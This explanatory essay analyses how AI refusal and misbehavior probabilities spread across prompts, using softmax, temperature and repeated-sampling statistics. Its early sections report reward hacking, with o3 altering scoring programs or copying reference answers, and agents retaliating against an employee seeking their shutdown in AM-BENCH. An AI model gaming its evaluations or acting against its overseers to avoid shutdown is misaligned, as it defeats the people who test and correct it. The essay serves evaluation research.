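Agents also misbehave by gaming the score of a task, which is called reward hacking. For instance, an agent might copy the answer the scoring program uses or alter that program so that any solution passes. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that the rate of reward hacking differed greatly between tasks. The model tested was an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025.

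In HCAST, a broad suite of tasks, o3 gamed the score in 0.7% of runs. It did so more than 43 times as often in RE-Bench, a narrower suite of AI research problems, which implies a rate of about 30% there. METR found gaming among the highest-scoring runs in three RE-Bench task families, and on one task o3 eventually gamed the score in every run, so the tasks clearly didn't share a common rate near 30%. The 0.7% for HCAST could come from a few tasks with high rates or from many with very low ones.

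Part of the gap might come from how METR looked for gaming. For RE-Bench, staff inspected unusually high scores by hand and then read every run in the three families where they had found gaming. For HCAST, a model flagged suspicious runs for staff to review. METR compared the model with high-score screening on another set of runs, and the model caught four of the five known cases. So missed cases are unlikely to explain a 43-fold difference, though five cases are too few to be sure.

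METR suggests that the tasks affected how often o3 misbehaved. In RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea of doing so. RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and the software that let the model act as an agent was different. These differences give good reason to expect different rates.

METR also tested four notes added to the instructions for one RE-Bench task, which was to make a model-training script run faster. It ran each version 20 times and checked whether o3's first reply described a plan to game the score. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and most runs still included such a plan. The fourth note presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, and 14 of 20 runs included a plan to game the score. That is consistent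 with a θ between about 48% and 85%, so this version may have an intermediate probability.

A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, ran the same task ten times and found gaming in all ten runs. θ could still be somewhat below one, since a θ of 0.75 would produce ten out of ten about 6% of the time. Forbidding the model to copy the reference solution made no difference. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the count to three in ten, a drop that would be very unlikely if the warning had no effect. Adding a single sentence can therefore lower a probability near one to a middling value, though this sentence also changed the situation by introducing a penalty.

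Later studies have found reward hacking in many more models and settings, but their published rates mostly average over tasks. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, such as logging sales or solving a coding problem with one faulty test. Every model gamed the score in most of the settings, and the settings with the highest rates differed from model to model.

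Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found reward hacking rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. Each model attempted ten different instances of each family of tasks, so the results don't give a θ for any one prompt. Closing off some of the shortcuts, for example by blocking the agent's access to files meant only for the grader, cut the average rate from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks gamed the score more often on harder versions, so a model with a low θ on an easy task may have a higher one on a difficult task.

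### Thirty-five agent scenarios, each run 25 times

In *AM-BENCH*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the widest set of repeated measurements for agents. They wrote 35 workplace scenarios and ran each one 25 times on ten models at temperature 1. Every scenario contains a threat to the agent and an opportunity to respond improperly. In one, an agent at an insurance company reviews the expense claims of an employee who wants it shut down, and could flag them as suspicious without good reason.

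Average misbehavior rates ranged from 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude's average corresponds to about two runs out of 875, so nearly all its probabilities must be close to zero. GPT-5.5 averaged 4.2% and never misbehaved in the five legal scenarios.

The models that misbehaved more often had a wider spread. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates in the legal scenarios included 96%, 36% and 4%, all far from its average of 62.1%. Grok 4.20 averaged 36.3%, and its rates in four of the five legal scenarios were between 16% and 32%. Sampling error for one scenario can be as large as 10 points, but a θ of 5% would produce a rate of 16% or more only about 3% of the time. Sampling error alone therefore probably doesn't explain many of the intermediate rates.

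Judging errors are also unlikely to account for them. The judge, GPT-5 mini, sometimes read neutral phrases as malicious, which could explain an isolated count of one run in 25. But when Zhang and colleagues removed both the threat and the opportunity, the judge found misbehavior in at most 1.3% of any model's runs. They also tested each half of the setup alone:

| Model | Neither | Threat only | Opportunity only | Threat and opportunity |
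|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7% | 14.1% | 35.1% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5% | 2.3% | 18.1% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

These edits change the situation, and most of the effects are in the expected direction. An agent has little reason to misbehave when it faces no threat and has no opening to exploit. GPT-5.4 mini, however, misbehaved slightly more often when the threat was absent.

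However, removing a threat also changes the prompt's wording, and in the insider-trading experiments, changing only the company name could move a model's rate by 45 points. Some of the smaller differences in the table may therefore come from wording. Testing several phrasings of each condition would show how much of each difference remains across wordings.

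## Why probabilities gather near zero and one

The clustering comes partly from the arithmetic that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities, and low temperatures strengthen it. Refusal also seems to be determined very early, often before the model writes its first word. The choice of test prompts and labels affects the shape of the distribution too. Researchers have tested some of these explanations by experiment, but others are only known to fit the data.

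### Turning scores into probabilities

At each step, a language model gives every token a score, which can be any number, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When there are only two tokens to choose from, the probabilities depend only on the difference between their scores. Suppose one token starts a refusal, the other starts an answer, and the first scores d points higher. The probability of refusal is then

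θ = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Rearranging gives d = ln[θ/(1−θ)], the log-odds of refusal. Each extra point of d multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but θ changes less when it is near 0 or 1. Increasing d from 0 to 3 points raises θ from 50% to 95%, and increasing it from 3 to 6 raises θ only to 99.8%.

If prompts differ from one another by many points, most of them will therefore have a θ near zero or one. Suppose their log-odds follow a normal distribution centered at zero with variance σ². The density of θ is the normal density of d divided by θ(1−θ), because the conversion squeezes a wide range of log-odds into a narrow range of θ near each end. The density is flat where

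d = σ²(2θ − 1).

One solution is always d = 0, where θ is one half. Near that point 2θ − 1 is about d/2, so the right-hand side is about σ²d/2. It grows faster than the left-hand side only if σ² exceeds 2, and two more solutions then appear, one on each side of zero. The distribution of θ has a single peak at one half when σ² is below 2, and two peaks with a dip between them when σ² is above 2.

With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, only about 0.3% of prompts have a θ below 5% or above 95%. That share rises to 33% with a standard deviation of 3 and 56% with a standard deviation of 5. If the mean and standard deviation are both 3, the average θ is about 80%, half of the prompts are above 95%, and 2% are below 5%. The refusal data have roughly this shape, with a tall peak near one and a small one near zero.

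Larsen's data are more polarized than that. At least three quarters of the variance lies between prompts, and the average refusal rate is about 83%. Normally distributed log-odds would need a standard deviation of roughly 7 or more to reproduce both figures, and an increase of 7 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1,100.

Such a wide spread is plausible. Changing the firm's name in the insider-trading scenario shifted Llama 3.3's log-odds of making the trade by as much as 2.3 points, and a change of topic could shift them much more. When θ is already near zero or one, a 2.3-point shift would barely change it. For example, it might move θ from 97.6% to 99.8%.

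However, the log-odds model doesn't explain why the spread is wide. Anyone can rewrite a set of probabilities between zero and one as log-odds, so a good fit mostly restates the polarization in other units. Training is one possible cause. If training rewards a model for refusing a certain prompt, the average reward keeps rising until θ reaches one, which favors a larger and larger gap between the scores. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning made models' replies to reasoning problems less varied, but these are only indirect evidence about refusals. Measuring refusal probabilities on the same prompts before and after safety training would directly test whether training widens the spread.

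### What temperature should do

Before applying softmax, the software divides every score by the temperature T, so the log-odds in a two-token choice become d/T. A prompt with θ = 0.1 at temperature 1 has log-odds of about −2.2. At temperature 0.5, they double to −4.4 and θ drops to about 0.012. At temperature 2, they halve to −1.1 and θ rises to 0.25.

Raising the temperature should therefore move every θ toward one half without any of them crossing it. If the log-odds of a set of prompts have a standard deviation of 3 at temperature 1, then 62% of the prompts would have a θ below 5% or above 95% at temperature 0.5, but only 5% of them would at temperature 2.

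*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of this rule for refusals. The researchers gave seven open models 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts and identified those each model refused at temperature 0. Under the rule, these prompts have refusal probabilities above one half, so the models should refuse them less often as the temperature rises. The researchers then drew ten replies to each of these prompts at temperatures 1, 1.5 and 2. The share of prompts with at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal rose with each increase in temperature for all seven models. It went from 3.2% to 5.9% to 15.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 16.9% to 25.8% to 38.2% for Gemma 4 E4B.

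Some evidence also supports the other half of the rule. Gemma 4 E2B refused 83.5% of the 200 harmful prompts in one test set at temperature 0 and 85.05% at temperature 2. The 167 prompts it refused at temperature 0 can't have raised the figure, so at temperature 2 it must have refused in at least 9% of its replies to the other 33.

Low temperature explains only part of the polarization. At temperature 1, Qwen 2.5 7B didn't refuse in about 5.5% of its replies to prompts it had refused at temperature 0. Each prompt was sampled ten times, so if every prompt had the same 5.5% chance, about 43% of them would have had at least one non-refusal. The actual figure was 17%, so the non-refusals were concentrated in a minority of prompts.

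Some of that concentration may come from truncated sampling, which all seven models used and which discards unlikely tokens before each draw. Qwen 2.5's settings, for example, keep only the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches 80%. If the model had only two possible tokens and the one leading to refusal had an 85% chance, the software would discard the other, and θ would be exactly one instead of 0.85.

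### Larsen's results by temperature

Larsen turned truncation off in *The Instability of Safety*, so its results show the effect of temperature more clearly, although it has only five replies per prompt at each setting. The table shows the percentage of prompts whose five replies did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
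| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Labels changed more often at higher temperatures, as the rule predicts, except that Qwen 3's rate of label changes stayed nearly the same above 0.3. If log-odds are spread widely and smoothly, the number of prompts with probabilities close enough to one half for their labels to change should be roughly proportional to the temperature. After subtracting the changes at temperature 0, which come from rounding and the judge, the rate at 0.3 should therefore be about 30% of the rate at 1.0. It is 41% for Llama, 46% for Qwen 2.5, 65% for Gemma and 88% for Qwen 3. The subtraction is a rough correction, but labels changed more often at low temperature than the rule suggests for all four models.

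The compliance results are harder to reconcile with the rule. *The Instability of Safety* reports its lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1.0. Most of these prompts have a low chance of compliance, which should rise with temperature. Prompts with a high chance should become less compliant, and in principle they could lower the overall rate, but the rule limits how much. When the temperature falls, a θ above one half can at most double, and a θ below one half can only shrink. Compliance at any lower temperature could therefore be no higher than 6%, but Larsen's other totals imply an average of about 7% over the three lower temperatures.

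Larsen suggests that replies at temperature 1.0 may be too incoherent to count as compliance. This is possible but untested. Howard and colleagues found that only 0.1% of Qwen 2.5's replies to harmful prompts at temperature 1 were incoherent or unclassifiable, though truncation helps keep text coherent. Replies may also have moved from full to partial compliance, but the two-token rule doesn't allow a third label.

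### The insider-trading scenario at different temperatures

The rule fits the insider-trading scenario better. *Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), a study for the Aithos Foundation, reports results from running this scenario on six models at several temperatures. At temperature 0, DeepSeek and Qwen made the illegal trade in about 3% of runs. At 0.5, DeepSeek made it in about 50% of runs and Qwen in about 25%, and most of the increase came before 0.3. Mistral's rate was high at temperature 0 and fell as the temperature rose. The Claude and GPT models stayed near zero at every temperature tested.

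All of these changes are in the predicted direction. Under the rule, Qwen's 25% at temperature 0.5 becomes 31% at 0.7, which is within the range of roughly 30% to 50% that Henselmans and Prinzhorn give for Qwen and DeepSeek at that temperature. DeepSeek's rate would fit if its two options were almost tied, with the trade slightly behind. But these are rounded figures for a single scenario, and even at temperature 0 the rates varied by 3% to 10% between runs. Aithos Foundation's *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* reports that in a later experiment, rewording the scenario had a much larger effect than temperature.

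A test at temperature 0 would have made DeepSeek and Qwen look almost as safe as Claude on this scenario. The polarization at temperature 0 came partly from the temperature setting itself.

### Why long replies need not follow the rule

A refusal rarely comes down to a choice between two tokens. Suppose every refusal opens with the same word, which has a probability of 0.4, while answers open with one of three words that have a probability of 0.2 each. θ is then 0.4. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so θ becomes

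0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04) = 0.57.

θ has risen from below one half to above it, which the two-token rule forbids. At temperature 0 the model would always refuse, because the refusal word is the likeliest single word.

Now suppose the three answers share a first word, which has a probability of 0.6, and diverge only at the second word. Each complete reply has the same probability as before, but halving the temperature now lowers θ to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31. The effect of temperature therefore depends on where the replies branch.

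Karan and Du proved that, in general, lowering the temperature at each token differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole replies. According to *Power-SMC* (2026), they differ because temperature sampling rescales the probabilities at every token, while sharpening whole replies would rescale them only once. An agent's decision may come after hundreds of tokens of reasoning, so there is even less reason to expect it to follow the two-token rule.

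Real refusals resemble the example with a single refusal word. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), the word "I" opened the large majority of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals and almost none of its compliant answers. The most common openings among replies that weren't refusals were "The" (31.2%) and "To" (28.2%). Because refusals mostly share one opening word while other replies are split among several, low temperatures may favor refusal on some prompts that the model would usually answer at temperature 1. This would help explain why Howard's models refused less at higher temperatures, but Larsen's compliance figures show the opposite trend.

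### Early commitment to a refusal

Without commitment, small chances of changing course would add up over a long reply. If a model had a 1% chance of abandoning a refusal at each of 100 tokens, it would abandon 63% of its refusals. If it could abandon a refusal only at the first token, the chance would stay at 1%. Commitment at the start of a reply can therefore keep θ close to zero or one.

According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, work from 2024 had already found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. That work also linked refusal to a single "direction" in the model's activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. This means that one weighted sum of those numbers tends to be high when a refusal is coming. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a related shortcut for estimating the chance of refusal, which is to add up the probabilities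 of typical refusal words at the first token.

Later studies measured how early and how firmly models commit to helping or refusing. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the reply began. Given one prompt that the model refused at temperature 0 and one that it didn't, the classifier identified the refused one more than 99% of the time for all seven models. Only 31 of 8,512 refusals at temperature 0 opened as if the model would comply and then explicitly declined.

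The classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence about θ than it looks, because the replies it predicts were generated at temperature 0. Such replies depend almost entirely on the prompt, so some function of the prompt must predict them. The accuracy shows that a very simple function is enough, but not how often the same model would refuse at temperature 1. A prompt with a θ of 0.6 could look certain to be refused at temperature 0.

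On harmful prompts that Qwen 2.5 refused at temperature 0, the share of replies with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5% at temperature 1 to 47.3% at temperature 2, but the share of coherent replies that weren't refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. When the model didn't use a standard opening, it mostly refused with different wording. Refusal therefore can't depend entirely on a particular first word, which favors the idea of an internal signal that persists after that word.

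It is less clear where that signal arises among the series of layers that process each token. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found that the tendency to refuse open-ended questions builds up gradually across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In Qwen 2.5, the word "sorry" became the top prediction only at layer 22 or 23 of 28, although Howard and colleagues caution that this doesn't show where the decision occurs.

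Such signals may also partly reflect wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined how Qwen3 1.7B declines questions it can't answer. The refusal signal in a late layer mainly predicted the word "As", which opens nearly all of those refusals. The study describes an opener as "a propensity, not a guarantee". Declining for lack of knowledge may work differently from refusing a harmful request.

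Early commitment makes each reply consistent, but replies to the same prompt can still differ from one another. If the first draw is equally likely to go either way and the model then sticks to the result, θ is one half. For θ to gather near zero and one across prompts, the outcome must be nearly settled before the first draw.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested reasoning models on 32 prompts per model for which different reasoning traces led to different outcomes. They cut each trace off after successive sentences and regenerated the rest ten times from each point. For the Llama-based DeepSeek model, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. For GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually during the reasoning.

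These experiments changed the trace and measured what followed, so they directly test whether the opening affects the outcome. But the researchers chose prompts on which the trace was decisive, so the results don't show how common such prompts are. On these prompts, early commitment produced intermediate values of θ because the model drew the decisive sentence at random.

### Prompts and labels chosen by the testers

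Larsen's prompts come from AdvBench and HarmBench, which were built to test whether models resist clearly harmful requests. Benchmarks like these contain few borderline cases, so most refusal probabilities will be high even if the model is unsure about borderline requests.

An average near zero or one also limits how many prompts can have intermediate probabilities. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts about biological research, refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for several models to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 can have a refusal probability of one half or less on at most about 10% of the prompts, since a larger share would pull its average below 94.9%. A model that averages 0.6% can have a probability of one half or more on at most 1.2% of them. These limits follow from the averages alone, so they aren't evidence about how the models work.

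A prompt that is clear-cut to its writer may not be clear-cut to a model. Three models refused more than half of the *RefusalBench* prompts designed as legitimate research requests. The shape of the distribution of refusal probabilities therefore depends on the combination of prompts and model.

Larsen's contrast between copyright requests, which drew unsteady responses, and self-harm requests, which drew steady ones, is the closest thing to a test of how prompt selection affects polarization. Selection can also reduce polarization. Yamaguchi and colleagues added borderline requests to get a mixture of outcomes, and scenarios for testing misbehavior often include a temptation strong enough to produce some misbehavior. A random sample of requests from real users, each repeated many times, would show how much of the polarization comes from benchmark design.

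Labeling can also push probabilities toward zero or one. Suppose a model gives the same partial answer every time, with some of the requested information and a warning. A judge with only two labels will label every reply a refusal or every reply compliance, depending on the rule. θ is then zero or one, even though each reply only partly complies. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) avoids this by using a separate partial compliance label for replies that deliver a recognizable part of the requested task.

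Partial answers made up 15.8% of the replies in *RefusalBench*, enough to affect the overall refusal rate. That rate was 30.2% when only direct and indirect refusals counted, and 47.3% when partial and non-responsive replies counted too.

When Larsen merged the three labels into two, the share of unstable prompts fell by about half, from 10.2% to 5.3% with partial answers counted as compliance and to 4.8% with them counted as refusals. Merging labels can never make a prompt's labels less consistent, so the share could not have risen, but it could have fallen by less. Still, about 90% of prompts were already stable with three labels, so forced choices explain only a small part of the polarization in these data.

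Using only two labels can also hide polarization. If a model's partial answers fall close to the line between refusal and compliance, small differences in wording or in the judge's reading will push some to each side. The measured θ would then be close to one half even though the model behaves nearly the same way every time.

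## What a single average rate conceals

Polarization has its largest effect when people reuse a prompt. Users often resubmit a request after a refusal, and a company may run an agent on the same instructions thousands of times. A failure here is any sample that shows the unwanted behavior. The three example sets all have an average failure rate of 10%, but repeated use gives very different results in each.

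### Ten tries at the same prompt

Suppose a user picks a prompt at random and submits it k times, starting a new conversation each time. If the prompt's failure probability is θ, the chance that all k tries avoid failure is (1−θ)^k, and the chance that all k fail is θ^k. Averaged over prompts, this gives

P(at least one failure) = 1 − E[(1−θ)^k]

P(failure every time) = E[θ^k].

In set A every θ is 0.1, so the chance of at least one failure in ten tries is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. In set C one prompt in ten always fails and the rest never do, so both chances stay at 10% however often the user tries. For set B, the lopsided Beta distribution, both chances fall between those of A and C.

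| Tries | At least one failure: A | B | C | Failure every time: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 14.5% | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 10% | 10^−10 | 1.3% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 41% | 10% | 10^−100 | 0.17% | 10% |

All three sets average one failure per ten tries. In set A, about 65% of the prompts fail at least once. In set B, 26% do, and those prompts fail nearly four times on average. In set C, any prompt that fails at all fails all ten times.

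Sets A and C are the two extremes. The chance of no failures in k tries, (1−θ)^k, curves upward as a function of θ, so its average is at least (1−μ)^k. The curve never rises above the straight line 1−θ, so its average is at most 1−μ. With a 10% average rate, the chance of at least one failure in ten tries is therefore between 10% and 65%, and the rate alone isn't enough to narrow that range.

Larsen's refusal data are close to the polarized end. About 6% of replies complied in full. If every prompt had shared that rate, about 71% of them would have produced at least one fully compliant reply in 20, but only 13% did.

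These formulas assume that tries on a given prompt are independent. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumption excludes retries that build on earlier ones, such as repairing code after reading an error message.

### The product formulas behind set B

The figures for set B come from a short calculation. Let Z(a, b) be the total area under the curve θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1), so that dividing the curve by Z(a, b) gives the Beta density. Multiplying the curve by 1−θ raises b by one, and therefore

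E[1−θ] = Z(a, b+1) / Z(a, b).

The mean of θ is a/(a+b), so this ratio equals b/(a+b). The same reasoning with b+1 in place of b gives the next ratio, (b+1)/(a+b+1), and so on. Multiplying by 1−θ a total of k times gives

E[(1−θ)^k] = b/(a+b) × (b+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (b+k−1)/(a+b+k−1).

Swapping the roles of a and b gives

E[θ^k] = a/(a+b) × (a+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (a+k−1)/(a+b+k−1).

In set B, a is 0.1 and b is 0.9. For ten tries, the first product is 0.9/1 × 1.9/2 × … × 9.9/10 = 0.740, so the chance of at least one failure is 26%. The second product, the chance that all ten tries fail, is 0.1/1 × 1.1/2 × … × 9.1/10 = 0.013.

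Each factor in the first product is the chance that the next try avoids failure, given that all earlier ones did. A random prompt from set B has a 10% chance of failing on the first try. That chance falls to 5% after one try without failure and to 1% after nine. It falls because tries without failure make it more likely that the prompt's θ is very low, not because the prompt has changed.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses equivalent formulas and extends them to mixtures of several Beta distributions. The result for a mixture is the weighted average of the results for its parts.

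### Equal averages in a test of banking agents

Recent agents show similar differences. In *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), four models each attempted 25 banking tasks eight times, working with a simulated employee who supplied information and changed instructions. A full pass required meeting every scored requirement. The same formulas apply here, although the behavior measured is success instead of failure.

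| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed at least once in 8 | Tasks passed all 8 times | Between-task share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 72% | 8% | 0.41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 56% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 76% | 4% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% | 0.12 |

The last column shows the between-prompt share, treating each task as a prompt. It is calculated using the published probability of passing a task on both of two attempts, which estimates E[θ²].

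Opus and Sol have nearly the same average, but Opus passed more tasks at least once, so a bank that could check each result and retry would probably do better with Opus. Sol looks better for a bank that needs the same task done correctly every time. Grok passed the most tasks at least once but none of them every time, so its results are much closer to set A than to set C.

These comparisons are uncertain because they cover only 25 tasks. Sol leads five to two in tasks passed all eight times, and Rupawalla found the differences in average pass rate inconclusive.

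### Exponential on each prompt, a power law on average

Trying each prompt thousands of times makes the prompts with the lowest probabilities of success matter more. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained a puzzle in the data from two earlier studies that allowed up to 10,000 tries per prompt. One study gave 128 math problems to Pythia, a family of small open models, and the other gave 159 harmful prompts to several larger models. A try succeeded if the model solved the problem or produced the harmful reply.

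For most models, the average success rate after k tries followed

−log(success rate) ≈ c × k^(−b),

where c and b are constants for each model. When the success rate is close to 100%, the left-hand side is about equal to the share of prompts still without a success. That share therefore follows a power law, which means that it falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in tries. For the largest Pythia model b was 0.37, so ten times as many tries left about 43% of the share that had remained before.

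The puzzle is that for an individual prompt, the chance of no success falls exponentially instead. After k tries it is (1−θ)^k, where θ is the prompt's chance of success on each try. With a θ of 1%, it is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000. Schaeffer and colleagues checked individual prompts and found this exponential fall.

The explanation is that prompts drop out at very different speeds. After k tries, nearly all prompts with a θ well above 1/k have had a success, so most of those left have a θ of about 1/k or less. The share left therefore depends on how densely prompts crowd near zero. Suppose the density of θ near zero is C × θ^(b−1), for some constant C. For small θ, (1−θ)^k is close to e^(−kθ), and the share without a success is approximately

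∫ C θ^(b−1) e^(−kθ) dθ = C Γ(b) k^(−b).

The gamma function Γ(b) is a fixed number for any given b, so the share follows a power law in k. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same relation with a change of variable.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the average follows a power law for large k, the density of θ near zero must be a power law with exponent b−1. The proof assumes that the density behaves smoothly near zero and that no group of prompts has a θ of exactly zero.

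Set B meets these conditions. Its density near zero is proportional to θ^(−0.9), so b is 0.1, and the share of prompts without a failure after k tries is about 0.94 × k^(−0.1). That share is 59% after 100 tries, 47% after 1,000 and 37% after 10,000. Set B needs about 19,000 tries to reach the 65% chance of at least one failure that set A reaches in ten. In set C, nine prompts in ten have a θ of zero, so the set doesn't meet the conditions and its share without a failure never falls below 90%.

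In the harmful-prompt data, the average success rate of one model, Llama 3 8B, approached 100% faster than any power law allows. Every prompt had produced a harmful reply within the permitted number of tries, and the distribution of θ had no heavy tail near zero. The theorem predicts this exception, because if no θ is below some minimum m, the share of prompts without a success after k tries is at most (1−m)^k, which falls exponentially.

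The curve for any finite set of prompts with nonzero probabilities must eventually become exponential, since the prompt with the lowest θ will outlast the others and its own curve is exponential. A power law measured on 159 prompts can therefore hold only over a limited range of k. The power law may also take many tries to appear. Kazdan and colleagues note that the average can follow a steep power law at first and a flatter one later, so when the aim is to solve problems, a curve fitted to the early tries would overestimate later success.

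The harmful-prompt data are less clean than the math data because the original researchers drew replies in batches of 60 and stopped sampling a prompt after its first success, so the number of tries depended on the results. Schaeffer and colleagues think this matters little for their main conclusion, which seems right because the theorems don't depend on the data.

It is less clear why the density of θ should be a power law near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark writers aim for a spread of difficulty and that researchers pay more attention to striking patterns. Neither explanation has much evidence. If log-odds followed a normal distribution, the density near zero would have no fixed exponent, and the average would resemble a power law only over a limited range.

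### The share above a threshold and the worst prompt

Two simple statistics capture some of what the average omits. The share above a threshold t is the fraction of prompts whose probability θ exceeds t. The worst-prompt probability is the highest θ in the set when the behavior is unwanted, or the lowest when it is wanted, as with refusals of harmful requests.

| Summary | Set A | Set B | Set C |
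|---|---|---|---|
| Share above 5% | 100% | 27% | 10% |
| Share above 20% | 0% | 16% | 10% |
| Share above 50% | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| Share above 90% | 0% | 1.4% | 10% |

The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison between prompt sets. Set A looks worst when we count the prompts above 5%, but best when we count those above 20%. The average rate μ still limits how many prompts can have a high probability θ, since the share with θ above a threshold t can't exceed μ/t. If the average rate is 10%, at most 20% of prompts can have a θ above one half.

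A threshold can also show where repairs would help most. In set B, the 8% of prompts that fail more than half the time produce about 57% of the failures, so fixing only those prompts would cut the average from 10% to about 4%. Set A has no such group, so lowering its average would require a change that affects prompts generally.

A single run can overstate how many questions an agent answers reliably. Kher and colleagues tested a web-search agent based on GPT-5.4 nano on 27 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. In a single run, it answered 17 correctly. Based on repeated runs, the most likely number of questions it would answer correctly more than 90% of the time was six.

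The worst-prompt probability is useful when one unreliable prompt would be a serious problem, but a single run can't estimate it, because one failure would put that prompt's estimated success rate at zero. Kher and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini on 15 simulated household tasks, and it failed four in a single run. In 15 repeated runs, it solved two of those four at least ten times each. There was a 0.9 posterior probability that even the hardest task had a success chance of at least 3%, so an agent that can retry would probably finish every task eventually.

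The worst case also depends on how many prompts the test includes. Ten random prompts from set B have a 14% chance of including one with a θ above 90%, and 100 prompts have a 77% chance. Adding prompts can make the worst case worse but never better, so comparing it across test sets of different sizes is misleading.

Some tests report the worst case across phrasings. On *IDP-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models protect other people's personal information, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 81.0% accuracy, but only 65.1% on the worst combination of question and phrasing.

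### Two models that tie only on average

Kher and colleagues also compared GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano on the opening questions of MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended conversations. A judge chose the better of the two models' replies to each question, and the researchers repeated each comparison 50 times. Here θ is the chance, for a given question, that the judge prefers GPT-4o mini's reply.

The judge preferred each model about half the time on average, but this average conceals differences between questions. GPT-4o mini had more than a 75% chance of winning on 23 questions, and GPT-4.1 nano did on about 20 others. Neither won consistently on the remaining 37 or so.

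The tie on average is therefore a poor guide for someone who mostly asks one type of question. A user who always chose the better model for each question would get the preferred reply at least about 63% of the time, instead of about half. That figure assumes a 75% chance on the 43 clear questions and an even chance on the rest.

Changing the judge can also alter many individual results while moving the average much less. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) varied the setup of a model judge on Arena-Hard, another benchmark that compares pairs of replies. Only 131 of 496 prompts kept the same verdict in every run of every setup. When the judge had to give only a label, the average score fell by 4.09 points out of 100, but 41.6% of the verdicts changed. About 13 of those 41.6 percentage points would be expected from rerunning the judges with no change in setup. Most of the changed verdicts became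 ties, and the effects of wins becoming ties and losses becoming ties partly cancel in the average.

### When users send a different mix of prompts

A test usually gives every prompt equal weight, but users send some prompts far more often than others. If prompt i makes up a fraction wᵢ of actual use, the failure rate in use is

μ_use = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_Nθ_N.

The rate in use equals the test average μ when every weight is 1/N. In set A, it equals μ whatever the weights, because every prompt has the same θ. In set C, it is the proportion of use that goes to the always-failing prompts, so it is 2% if users send those prompts 2% of the time and 30% if they send them 30% of the time.

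In general, the gap μ_use − μ equals the covariance between θᵢ and Nwᵢ, the ratio of prompt i's frequency in use to its frequency in the test. The gap is large when users favor prompts with unusually high or low probabilities, and it can be larger when probabilities vary more across prompts. Polarization therefore makes an average more sensitive to the choice of test prompts.

METR found that o3 gamed its score in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench and 0.7% on HCAST. The average rate would be about 15% if half the runs came from each suite, and about 3.6% if one run in ten came from RE-Bench.

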